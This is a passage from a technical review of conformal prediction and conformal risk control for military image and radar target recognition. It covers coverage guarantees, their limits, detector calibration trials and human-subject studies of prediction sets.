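$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty set})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{one label})}.$$

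If a two-class classifier has 90% coverage and no empty sets, and half its sets contain both labels, then its single-label sets are wrong 20% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a system reports both labels for 90% of images and a single wrong label for the remaining 10%. Its coverage would be 90% even though all its single-label sets would be wrong.

Real recognizers usually do better than this. In the skin-condition test, single-label sets were right more often than the target required, because a network's most confident answers tend to be its most accurate. But this depends on the network, and calibration doesn't ensure it. The misreading appears even in careful work. Malz and colleagues write of a one-label set that "we can guarantee that this label is the true label" with probability $1-\alpha$, but calibrating each class separately, as they did,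 doesn't provide that guarantee.

Class-conditional calibration guarantees coverage for each true class, but it doesn't tell the operator how often a particular reported set is correct. Suppose a system has two labels, truck and launcher, and 95% coverage of each. Among 1,000 objects, 990 are trucks and 10 are launchers. About 50 trucks will get a set that omits "truck", and if no set is empty, all of these sets are {launcher}. At most ten real launchers can get the same set. So at most about one in six {launcher} reports is correct, despite 95% coverage for both classes, and this proportion falls as launchers become rarer.

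### Acting only on selected cases

Coverage can fail for any group of objects selected by the system's output, including those with single-label sets. People rarely act on every object a system classifies, and the ones they pick for a threatening label, a high score or a small set are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set as a whole. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the {active} prediction sets were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%.

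A developer can restore coverage for the selected cases by calibrating on cases that the same rule would have selected. Suppose the rule is to act only when an existing system reports one label. The developer gathers fresh labelled images, runs the system on them and keeps those with one-label sets. Suppose 159 images remain, and the single label is right for 140 of them. For 90% coverage, the new threshold must be the 144th smallest score of the true labels. This is higher than the old threshold, because only 140 true labels scored at or below the old one. With the new threshold, coverage among selected objects is at least 90%, but some of their sets will now include a second label, so this method doesn't guarantee a reliable single answer.

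In this example the rule looks at one image at a time, so "selected" is simply another Mondrian group. Other rules compare objects with one another, such as "inspect the ten highest-scoring objects in this batch". For these, Jin and Ren go through the calibration images one by one, put each in the place of the new object, and rerun the rule. They keep the images for which the selection would have come out the same way. This gives

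$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid \text{object } n+1 \text{ selected}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for any rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result in their textbook. Both require a rule that the developer can rerun on the calibration images. If a commander chooses targets by judgement, or uses intelligence that the calibration records lack, the developer can't reconstruct the selection, and neither result applies.

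This guarantee also differs from control of the "false coverage rate", a distinction that matters when reading a supplier's claim. The false coverage rate is the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the truth, and that share counts as zero when nothing is selected. Jin and Ren show that, for a single new object, any ordinary 90% set therefore keeps the rate below 10% without correcting for selection. A system that selects one object in twenty could produce sets that miss the truth for every selected object and still meet this standard.

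For users who need one label with a known accuracy, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification instead. The system reports its top label only when the softmax score exceeds a cut-off. The developer chooses the cut-off so that, with high probability, the reported labels reach the target accuracy. This method also needs many labelled images, because a strict cut-off leaves few examples for estimating accuracy.

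### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each image

The strongest guarantee would apply to the particular image on the screen:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every image } x.$$

No useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, credit the basic result to Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for lists of labels. It assumes that the probability of exactly the same image recurring is zero, which is realistic for sensor data with thousands of noisy pixels.

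1. Pick any image $x$ and any label $y$, however absurd, such as a sharp picture of a tank and the label "bus".
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one, except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ a case is exactly this image with "bus" as its true label. Whenever this exact image appears in the second world, the right answer is "bus".
3. A method that works for all possible data must work in the second world too. There it must include "bus" in the set for this image with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
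4. A calibration set of $n$ images from the second world contains the planted case with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. With 199 images and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the two worlds almost always produce the same kind of data, so the method must behave almost identically in both. In the real world it therefore includes "bus" with probability at least $1-\alpha-n\varepsilon$.
5. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the probability is at least $1-\alpha$.

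The same argument works for every label and every image. At 90% coverage, each of the five labels must be in each set at least 90% of the time, so the average set has at least 4.5 labels, no fewer than if the scores were random noise. This holds for every realistic distribution of images, including easy ones.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage for every group of images that makes up at least 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to do this is to require 99.5% marginal coverage. The overall error rate is then at most $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's error rate is at most 5%. Their main theorem, which concerns numerical predictions such as a change in blood pressure, shows that essentially no method can do better. For the five-label recognizer, all 199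 calibration images would be needed just to set a threshold for 99.5% coverage.

Coverage is difficult to guarantee for every group of images because the possible groups include collections that nobody would name, such as exactly the images that the recognizer gets wrong. Adaptive scores like APS make coverage more even across easy and hard images in practice, but they can't guarantee it for each image.

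### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Much more is possible if the developer lists the groups that matter beforehand. Mondrian calibration does this for groups that don't overlap, but military conditions do overlap. An image can be a night image, a long-range image and a desert image at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by letting the threshold vary with the image. In its simplest form, the threshold is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the image belongs to, and the method fits them all together on the calibration scores. For a list $\mathcal{G}$ of $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups, every group $G$ on it then satisfies

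$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} \in G\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)}.$$

The lower bound guarantees the target coverage, and the upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed it. A randomized version achieves the target exactly. With 999 calibration images and five groups, a group that makes up 20% of cases has coverage between 90% and 92.5%. For a group that makes up 2%, the upper bound is 115%, which has no effect because coverage can't exceed 100%. Coverage for that group is still at least 90%, but the sets may be much larger than necessary.

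The guarantee covers only the listed groups. If the list has "night" and "desert", each gets 90% coverage, but coverage of desert images taken at night could be much lower unless the developer lists that combination too. The groups must depend on the image and its recorded conditions, not on the true label. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to overlapping groups defined by image and label together, such as civilian trucks at night.

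*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the method of Gibbs and colleagues and found its sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger. The method also computes a new threshold for every image, which may be a problem on a small onboard processor. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a short list of conditions that commanders care about. A longer list loosens the upper bound on coverage for every group and still can't guarantee coverage for each individual image.

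### When the calibration labels are uncertain

All these guarantees concern the label in the calibration records. If image analysts supplied the labels, the sets cover what analysts would call the object. Suppose they would mislabel a share $\eta$ of objects. The set contains the true label whenever it contains the analysts' label and the analysts are right, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{true label in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha-\eta.$$

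If prediction sets are calibrated to contain the analysts' label 90% of the time, and the analysts mislabel 5% of images, the sets could contain the true class as little as 85% of the time. A test on images labelled by the same analysts would still show 90% coverage.

The effect depends on the kind of error. If the mistakes are random, the recognizer usually gives the wrong labels high nonconformity scores, which raise the threshold. The mistakes then account for about half of the permitted misses, and coverage of the true label rises to about 95%, with larger sets. Errors that the recognizer shares with the analysts are more dangerous. If analysts call every blurred truck a military truck, a recognizer trained on their labels learns to do the same. The wrong labels then get low scores, and the sets omit "civilian truck". The risk is greatest when the recognizer helps to produce its own calibration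 labels. Malz and colleagues, who classified noise in gravitational-wave detectors, had to use "true" labels that combined volunteers' votes with the output of the algorithm they were calibrating. They acknowledged that these labels may not always be accurate.

Sometimes the image itself doesn't settle the matter and competent analysts disagree. Ordinary calibration takes the majority vote and discards the disagreement. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps it. If three of five analysts say T-72 and two say T-62, the method makes many copies of the calibration set and draws the label at random in each, so that about 60% of copies have T-72 and 40% have T-62. For a new image, it computes for each candidate label $k$ and each copy $j$ the share of scores at least as high as the candidate's,

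$$p_k^{\,j} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i^{\,j} \ge s(x,k)\}}{n+1},$$

and includes the label if the average over all copies is above $\alpha$. Averaging weakens the guarantee from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, because the copies share the same images and their results depend on one another. A nominal 90% set is then guaranteed only 80%. Walls and colleagues restored $1-\alpha$ by using the highest value among the copies in place of the average. This amounts to building a set from each copy and reporting every label that appears in any of them.

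The galaxy study by Walls and colleagues shows how much the method depends on the annotators. Eight astronomers supplied 4,641 labels, which brought the average to 4.7 per image when combined with the original catalogue. At 84% coverage, almost every prediction set had one label. At 85%, a large share had two or three, and some images went straight from one label to all three. Several astronomers said they chose one common type by default whenever an image was too blurred to judge, which made doubtful images look unanimous. Walls and colleagues think this gave many calibration images nearly identical scores, which would explain the jump, and may have pushed coverage below the target. They couldn't check, since nobody can establish a distant galaxy's true type. They concluded that the difficulty of obtaining suitable labels severely limits the method in their field.

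Military developers have one advantage, because a vehicle has a definite type that someone can verify on the ground. They can label images of known vehicles on a test range without relying on analysts' judgment, which can be wrong. For images captured over hostile territory, analysts' opinions may be the only labels available. Recording each analyst's label and confidence separately would then help, since a single agreed label doesn't show how much the analysts doubted it.

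## Trials on radar, drone and satellite data

Prediction sets can be short even when a developer has only a few hundred labelled aerial images. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested them on drone footage from YouTube showing seven kinds of event, such as fires, floods and traffic collisions. Taking one frame from each five-second clip gave 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. That is too few to train a large network from scratch, so Pourkamali-Anaraki retrained only the last layers of three existing networks. The table gives average results over 50 random splits of the images.

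| Network | Score | Coverage, 80% target | Labels per set | Coverage, 90% target | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | One minus softmax | 81% | 1.14 | 91% | 1.75 |
| MobileNet | APS | 92% | 1.86 | 95% | 2.48 |
| DenseNet | One minus softmax | 81% | 1.16 | 90% | 1.84 |
| DenseNet | APS | 90% | 1.89 | 94% | 2.61 |
| ResNet | One minus softmax | 80% | 1.06 | 89% | 1.62 |
| ResNet | APS | 89% | 1.70 | 93% | 2.29 |

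A set of randomly chosen labels would have to contain an average of 6.3 of the seven labels to reach 90% coverage, so an average set size below two is useful. The larger sets also made sense in the examples shown. For a traffic accident in light that resembled a fire, the system reported both "fire" and "traffic collision". MobileNet did about as well as ResNet with a seventeenth of the parameters, which matters for a drone with a small processor. RAPS usually gave slightly larger sets than APS, as expected with only seven labels.

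Pourkamali-Anaraki recommends APS and RAPS for high-stakes use because their coverage stayed well above the target. But the choice of score doesn't explain the excess, because with 261 calibration images and no ties, coverage should exceed the target by at most 1/262, or 0.4 percentage points, for any score. The software probably also included the label that carries the running total past the threshold, which makes every set larger. A user who wants 95% coverage can use the plain score with a 95% target, and the study doesn't compare APS and RAPS with that option.

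Coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of about three points at the 90% target and four to five at the 80% target. The Beta-Binomial formula predicts 3.4 and 4.5 points for these numbers of calibration and test images. The variation is therefore close to what random splits should produce, and the results give no evidence about coverage when a drone flies over a different country or in another season.

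### Radar and vehicles missing from the list

Radar developers have few real images to work with, and they also face "open set" problems, in which some objects belong to none of the recognizer's classes. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, addressed both problems for synthetic aperture radar. They used transfer learning to adapt deep networks with only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration, then corrected the networks' confidence scores and built prediction sets from them. Only the abstract is openly available, and it doesn't report the number of images, target rate, coverage or set size, so it can't show how well the method works.

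Objects of types missing from the label list (the open-set case) limit any such method. If 10% of objects are of unlisted types and the prediction sets cover 90% of the rest, only 81% of all objects get a set containing the right label. Adding the label "other" helps only if the calibration data include vehicles like the unknown ones the system will encounter. A developer can collect some unlisted vehicles but cannot check that they resemble an enemy's new one.

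Edmund Zelnio, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, continued this work on unknown vehicles. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained groups of networks on simulated radar images and at most 250 measured ones, then tested them on other measured images. The system gives an object a single label, or rejects it if the feature vector just before the network's output layer is too short. The networks were trained to reject three vehicle types, and the test included further types they had never seen.

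Flynn and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximized the gap between the rates of correct and false rejection, which doesn't fix either rate in advance. Conformal calibration could fix the false rejection rate, though it wouldn't limit how many unknown vehicles are accepted. With 99 calibration images of listed vehicles, rejecting any object whose feature length is below the fifth smallest would wrongly reject 5% of listed vehicles, if the data are exchangeable.

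### Birds and drones

Airport radar poses a simpler problem with two labels, "bird" and "drone". *Inductive Conformal Prediction Enhanced LSTM-SNN Network* (2024) combines split conformal prediction, also called inductive, with a network that processes sequences and passes signals as discrete spikes. The system reports a confidence and a credibility for each identification. In conformal prediction, these usually come from p-values. A label's p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as that label's score. Credibility is the highest p-value, so a low credibility means that neither label fits the radar data well. Confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value, so a high confidence means that the competing label fits badly.

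The openly available abstract gives 98% as an example of a coverage level and reports good recognition on airport radar data. It doesn't state how often the system reported both labels, so the error rate of its single-label sets is unknown. The abstract also doesn't mention a test at another airport or with another radar. Çayli, Xiao and Wang (2026) apply conformal prediction to locating drones by sound, where the system must also recognize recordings that contain only noise.

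### Objects that the detector never finds

All these systems label objects that have already been found. A detector must also search a wide image and draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object. If it draws no box around a truck, the truck gets no prediction set, however well the labels are calibrated. If a detector finds 80% of the vehicles and the prediction sets contain the right label for 90% of those, only 72% of all the vehicles get a set with the right label. The supplier can still truthfully claim 90% coverage of detected objects.

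The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has studied conformal prediction for military surveillance. Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) cite the Tyche satellite as their motivation in *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, the slides for their paper *The Uncertain Object*. UK Space Command launched the 150 kg satellite in August 2024 to take daytime images and video. Tyche can process images in orbit but has little bandwidth for sending them to the ground, so the researchers chose the smallest version of YOLOv5, a common detection network. They trained one model on satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and another on drone images of objects floating at sea.

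YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image, then discards most of them according to settings such as a minimum score. Developers often leave these settings at their defaults. Copley and colleagues instead chose them using conformal risk control, assuming that the initial boxes include every object of interest.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from "does the set contain the true label?" to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system reports more. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three colleagues introduced it in 2022. For detection, a natural loss is the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector misses. Let $\lambda$ control how many boxes the system keeps, for example all those with a score of at least $1-\lambda$. If calibration image $i$ contains $m_i$ objects, its loss is

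$$L_i(\lambda) = \frac{\text{number of objects in image } i \text{ without a matching box}}{m_i}.$$

The developer chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and uses this value, $\hat\lambda$, for every new image. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha,$$

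so the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most $\alpha$. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.3$, the losses may add up to at most 29, an average of 29.3% per image.

The proof resembles the one for prediction sets. If we also knew the new image's loss, we could find $\lambda^*$, the smallest value at which the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new image's expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the expected average, so it is also at most $\alpha$. The 1 added in the formula is the largest possible loss for the new image, so $\hat\lambda$ is never smaller than $\lambda^*$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more boxes, which never raises the loss, so the bound also holds at $\hat\lambda$. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

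The guarantee applies to the false negative rate averaged over images, not over objects, so a detector can meet it and still miss most objects. Suppose nine images contain one vehicle each, which the detector finds, and a tenth contains 91 vehicles, all of which it misses. The average false negative rate is 10%, although the detector missed 91 of 100 vehicles. Empty images cause a similar problem if the developer counts their false negative rate as zero. If 80% of images are empty, the detector can miss half the objects in each of the others and still average 10%. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of all objects missed and for results on images that contain at least one object.

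Conformal risk control also can't recover an object if the network never proposed a box for it. If the initial boxes miss 15% of objects in the average image, no setting will bring the false negative rate down to 10%. The assumption that the initial boxes include every object therefore needs to be checked on labelled images, especially for small or camouflaged objects.

### Error rates and false alarms in the Dstl trials

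Copley and colleagues tested error rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the satellite images and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the drone images. They considered both the false negative rate and miscoverage, which in its usual form counts an image as a failure if the detector misses even one object. For each error rate they tried two scores. The object score estimates whether a box contains any object, and the confidence score multiplies this by the highest class probability. The object score seems more natural for finding objects, because doubt about an object's type doesn't lower it.

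They measured the growth in the number of reported boxes as a "detection multiple". The slides chart the results but give no headline figure for the extra detections. The number grows because both models gave some real objects scores close to zero, where much of the clutter also scores. In an invented image with ten vehicles, for example, a cut-off of 0.25 might find seven of them with three false alarms, while finding nine might require a cut-off of 0.01 and bring 60 false alarms. The analyst would then have 69 boxes to check instead of ten. Conformal risk control limits missed objects but not false alarms, and the slides warn that too many false alarms would frustrate analysts.

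This probably explains why the satellite trials used such lenient rates. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the detector may miss half the objects in an average image and still meet its guarantee. Even $\alpha = 0.3$ permits far more misses than most commanders expecting a complete search would accept. The sensor also limits the trial, since a tank is only about two pixels long at 3.5 metres per pixel. The trial is therefore better evidence about finding large objects than about telling one vehicle type from another.

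Copley and colleagues concluded that conformal methods can be used to choose YOLO settings that guarantee low error rates, and proposed using these methods in the checks a model must pass before entering service. The two models had very different score distributions, so a developer can't use one model's cut-off for the other. Each new model or sensor needs its own calibration images.

### Enlarging the bounding boxes

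A detector can find a vehicle but cut off part of it. Conformal prediction can correct this by adding a margin to each box. In a simple version, the nonconformity score is the furthest distance by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side:

$$s = \max\big(\hat x_{\text{left}} - x_{\text{left}},\; x_{\text{right}} - \hat x_{\text{right}},\; \hat y_{\text{top}} - y_{\text{top}},\; y_{\text{bottom}} - \hat y_{\text{bottom}}\big).$$

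The hats mark the predicted edges, and $y$ increases down the image. The developer computes this score for every calibration object that the detector found, takes the $k$-th smallest as before, and adds that many pixels to all four sides of each new box. The enlarged box then contains the whole true box with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Guarantees of this kind apply only to detected objects, as Cyusa Mukama (2024) notes in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*.

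A fixed margin affects small objects most. Adding three pixels on every side turns a box of 20 by 10 pixels into one of 26 by 16, more than doubling its area, but enlarges a box of 200 by 100 by only 9%. The margin also reduces intersection over union, the usual measure of accuracy, which divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the small box had matched the object perfectly, this measure would fall from 100% to 48%. Margins proportional to box size avoid some of this.

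Copley and colleagues found that many boxes on the satellite images hardly changed in size at an error rate of 0.2. But a poor model could make them much larger, as stricter error rates generally did. An analyst who needs to see a whole object would probably accept somewhat loose boxes. For a system that must separate vehicles parked side by side, a box that includes the neighbouring vehicle may be worse than one that cuts off a gun barrel.

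The right margin can also depend on the type of object, which the system doesn't know for certain. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) first build a prediction set of labels, then use the largest margin that any label in the set requires. If the labels and the margins each have an error rate of 5%, both are right for at least 90% of detected objects. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies both techniques to a detector of railway signals, a safety-critical task with fewer deliberate attempts to deceive the sensor than in target recognition.

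### Trials under changed conditions

Of the four trials closest to military recognition, only the radar study by Chakravarthy and colleagues describes a real change between training and use, namely vehicles of unlisted types. The event study by Pourkamali-Anaraki used only random splits. Copley and colleagues at Dstl listed monitoring satellite data for drift as future work, and neither their slides nor their paper's abstract reports a test with a new place, season or sensor.

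Some later civilian work tests such changes. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tests boxes and label sets on data like that used for calibration and on data from a different domain. *Onboard conformal prediction for domain shift in Earth observation* (German Aerospace Center, 2025) addresses satellites that, like Tyche, process their own images, though only its abstract is openly available.

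*Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (2025) uses conformal calibration to mark hazards on maps from satellite data, so that a vehicle can plan a route around them. On two benchmarks, the method covered up to six times as much of the hazardous area as the methods it was compared with, and cut hazardous violations during navigation by up to about half. According to the abstract, it also stayed robust under distribution shift, but good results under the tested shifts don't extend the guarantee to other shifts.

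*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports a less favourable result for conformal risk control, which it used to limit the share of blood vessels that a network misses in photographs of the retina. The images came from three public databases, with three cameras and three groups of patients. The study found that exchangeability failed between the databases "in the way that matters most for safety". The Dstl detector's settings came from the same formula, so a cut-off set on one satellite's images could let a detector on another satellite miss far more objects than the stated rate.

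## How people perform when shown prediction sets

A prediction set leaves the final choice of label to a person, so its value depends on how well people choose. In the large experiments described here, people with prediction sets usually gave more correct answers than people without help. But the participants were members of the public working online, not trained operators, and the experiments did not test what happens when a system's coverage falls far below the claimed rate.

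### Prediction sets and top-three lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 people. Each person worked on one of three tasks: naming household objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence as, for example, a company or a politician. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three highest-scoring labels, and 50 saw a conformal set built with RAPS. Everyone could choose any label.

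To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top-three lists contained the right label in the calibration data, then calibrated the prediction sets to contain it at the same rate. The screen showed this rate alongside the suggestions.

| Task | Possible labels | Model's top label correct | Coverage of top-three lists | Coverage of prediction sets | Average set size | Effect of sets compared with lists |
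|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.5 means that the average person with prediction sets did better than about 69% of the people with top-three lists. All three differences were statistically significant. Prediction sets had larger effects, from 0.8 to 1.0, when compared with no help.

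Prediction sets helped people more than top-three lists did, even though the sets included the correct label in slightly fewer test cases, so higher coverage can't explain the advantage. The sets were shorter on average, and their varying size showed people how uncertain the model was about each case. Either difference could explain the advantage, and the trial doesn't separate them. Prediction sets helped most when they contained a single label, although the coverage guarantee doesn't apply separately to single-label sets.

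Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster. People who saw them were clearly faster on the names task, but on the emotions task, people without help had the lowest average time. The time spent reading and comparing suggestions can cancel out the benefit of a shorter list.

The model alone did better than the assisted people on two of the three tasks, emotions and names. People identified 59.1% of emotions correctly with prediction sets and 55.4% with top-three lists, while the model's top label was correct 67.2% of the time. The sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, so people often chose a wrong label when the right one was in the set. In simulations, Ding and colleagues use an idealized "expert verifier" whose accuracy equals the coverage of the sets. Participants in the emotions task scored more than 30 percentage points below that ideal. A military buyer should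 therefore compare assisted operators with the recognizer alone as well as with unaided operators.

For bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, which the model handled badly, assisted people tended to be less accurate than unaided people. For backpacks, books and candles, where the model was strong, assisted people were sometimes more accurate than both the model and unaided people. Cresswell and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Still, it suggests that if a recognizer is weak on civilian trucks, for example, an operator may not correct its errors and may even repeat them.

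### How closely people follow the stated coverage

The adoption rate is the share of answers that people choose from the prediction set. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, it was close to the coverage stated on the screen.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption of top-three lists | Adoption of prediction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

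When the researchers repeated the object task with a weaker network and a stated coverage of about 80%, the adoption rate again stayed close to coverage. People therefore seem to adjust their reliance to the stated coverage or to the quality of the sets. The trial doesn't show which of the two they respond to, because participants saw the correct answer after every response and could learn from experience how much to trust the system.

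An operator in combat seldom gets such quick feedback and may have only the stated coverage rate to rely on. Suppose a system's stated coverage is 94%, but a distribution shift has reduced actual coverage to 70%, and operators still take 95% of their answers from the sets. The sets omit the true label in 30% of cases, and operators choose a label outside the set in only 5%, so at least 25% of their answers must be wrong.

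The trial also differs from military work in its timing. Participants saw each object for only 0.22 seconds, which made the task harder, but could take as long as they liked to answer. Operators may still have the vehicle on the screen but little time to decide. Participants also had only 20 practice examples. The researchers gave every class the same number of images, whereas some vehicles on a battlefield are far rarer than others.

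### Normal and corrupted images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested people on images unlike those used for calibration. They recruited 600 people online and gave each 16 photographs to label. Four were normal, and the researchers had corrupted the other twelve with heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. Participants could search for any of the 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The others saw the network's top label, its top ten labels or a RAPS prediction set with a target coverage of 95%.

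| Help | Correct on normal images | Correct on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Top label | 74% | 59% |
| Top ten labels | 76% | 59% |
| Prediction set | 73% | 63% |
| Network alone | 73% | 52% |

On normal images, people did slightly worse with prediction sets than with the simpler displays, and large sets seem to be part of the reason. On normal images that the network found hard, people with prediction sets were right 74% of the time when the sets were relatively small (8 labels on average) and 53% when they were large (about 51 labels). The images with large sets were probably harder, so set size may not explain the whole difference.

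On corrupted images that were easy for the network, all the displays contained the right label. Yet people shown prediction sets were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for people shown the top label and 86% for those shown the top ten. Only the top-label and top-ten displays included softmax scores, which may explain part of the difference. A developer could test prediction sets that include scores.

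Prediction sets had their advantage on the hard corrupted images, but it depended on which images the researchers compared.

| Help | Images with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Images with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top label | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

People with prediction sets did about twice as well as people without help on the images with smaller sets, but no better on the images with larger sets. Each column covers only ten photographs, and the statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between individual photographs within a group. The published intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about new images.

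These results don't show how people behave when a coverage guarantee fails, because 38 of the 40 corrupted photographs in the experiment had a prediction set containing the true label, exactly the 95% target. Coverage over all the images that the researchers corrupted was lower, from 91% with defocus blur down to 72% with glass blur, so participants saw a favourable sample. The sets mostly kept the true label because they grew. For hard images, the median size rose from 15 labels on normal photographs to between 41 and 63 on corrupted ones, depending on the type of corruption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future studies test people with sets whose coverage has fallen.

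The top-ten lists give some idea of what such a study might find. On the hard images with larger prediction sets, these lists contained the true label only 20% of the time. People who saw them were right 30% of the time, 22 percentage points less than people with no help. The lists had no coverage guarantee, so prediction sets that missed the true label as often despite a stated coverage of 95% might mislead people even more.

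Participants also relied heavily on the sets and overestimated their value. For corrupted images, 48% of those with prediction sets took all their answers from the sets, compared with 25% of those with top-ten lists. Participants with prediction sets said they would pay an average of $1.78 to use them again in a similar task, although the sets had raised average earnings by only about $0.98. In a smaller study by Varun Babbar and colleagues, with 15 people per group, participants trusted prediction sets more than single labels. However, the researchers had picked the images by hand, so the coverage guarantee did not apply.

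Participants took about 20 minutes for 16 photographs, more than a minute each, which is closer to the pace of an image analyst at a desk than to that of a crew under fire. The corruption also made the photographs harder for people to recognize. A new paint scheme might make a recognizer less accurate without affecting an experienced operator, who might then gain more from ignoring the sets than this experiment suggests.

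### Making people choose from the set

Some systems don't let people choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this strict design with a lenient one that added the option "Other". They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about noisy images with 16 possible labels, including truck, car, boat and airplane. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

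People did better under the strict design at every competitive error rate. With the lenient design, they sometimes found the right label when the set omitted it, but they more often chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. This only partly explains the result, because some of those wrong labels were also in the set, so the strict design would have allowed them too.

The same data confirm that people choose more accurately from smaller sets, provided the set contains the true label and the image isn't very easy. Smaller sets are also more likely to omit the true label, so the developer faces a trade-off. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore chose the error rate by measuring people's accuracy. Their method assumes that a person who picks the right label from a large set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it, so one answer gives information about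 many possible thresholds. With 120 calibration images there are up to 120 thresholds, and about seven well-chosen answers give some information about all of them. Finding the best threshold still takes many repetitions, and the developer must know the true labels.

The strict design has an obvious cost. If the set omits the true label, even a person who recognizes the object must answer wrongly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define harm as a case in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the same assumption about smaller sets, the average harm is

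$$H = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat Y = Y \text{ and } Y \notin C(X)\big),$$

where $\hat Y$ is the person's unaided answer. A developer can estimate this before deployment by asking people to label the calibration images without help. If people are right 76% of the time, the sets miss 10% of true labels, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then $H = 0.76 \times 0.10$, or 7.6%. Harm is lower if people and the recognizer find the same images difficult, as Cresswell and colleagues observed in their tasks.

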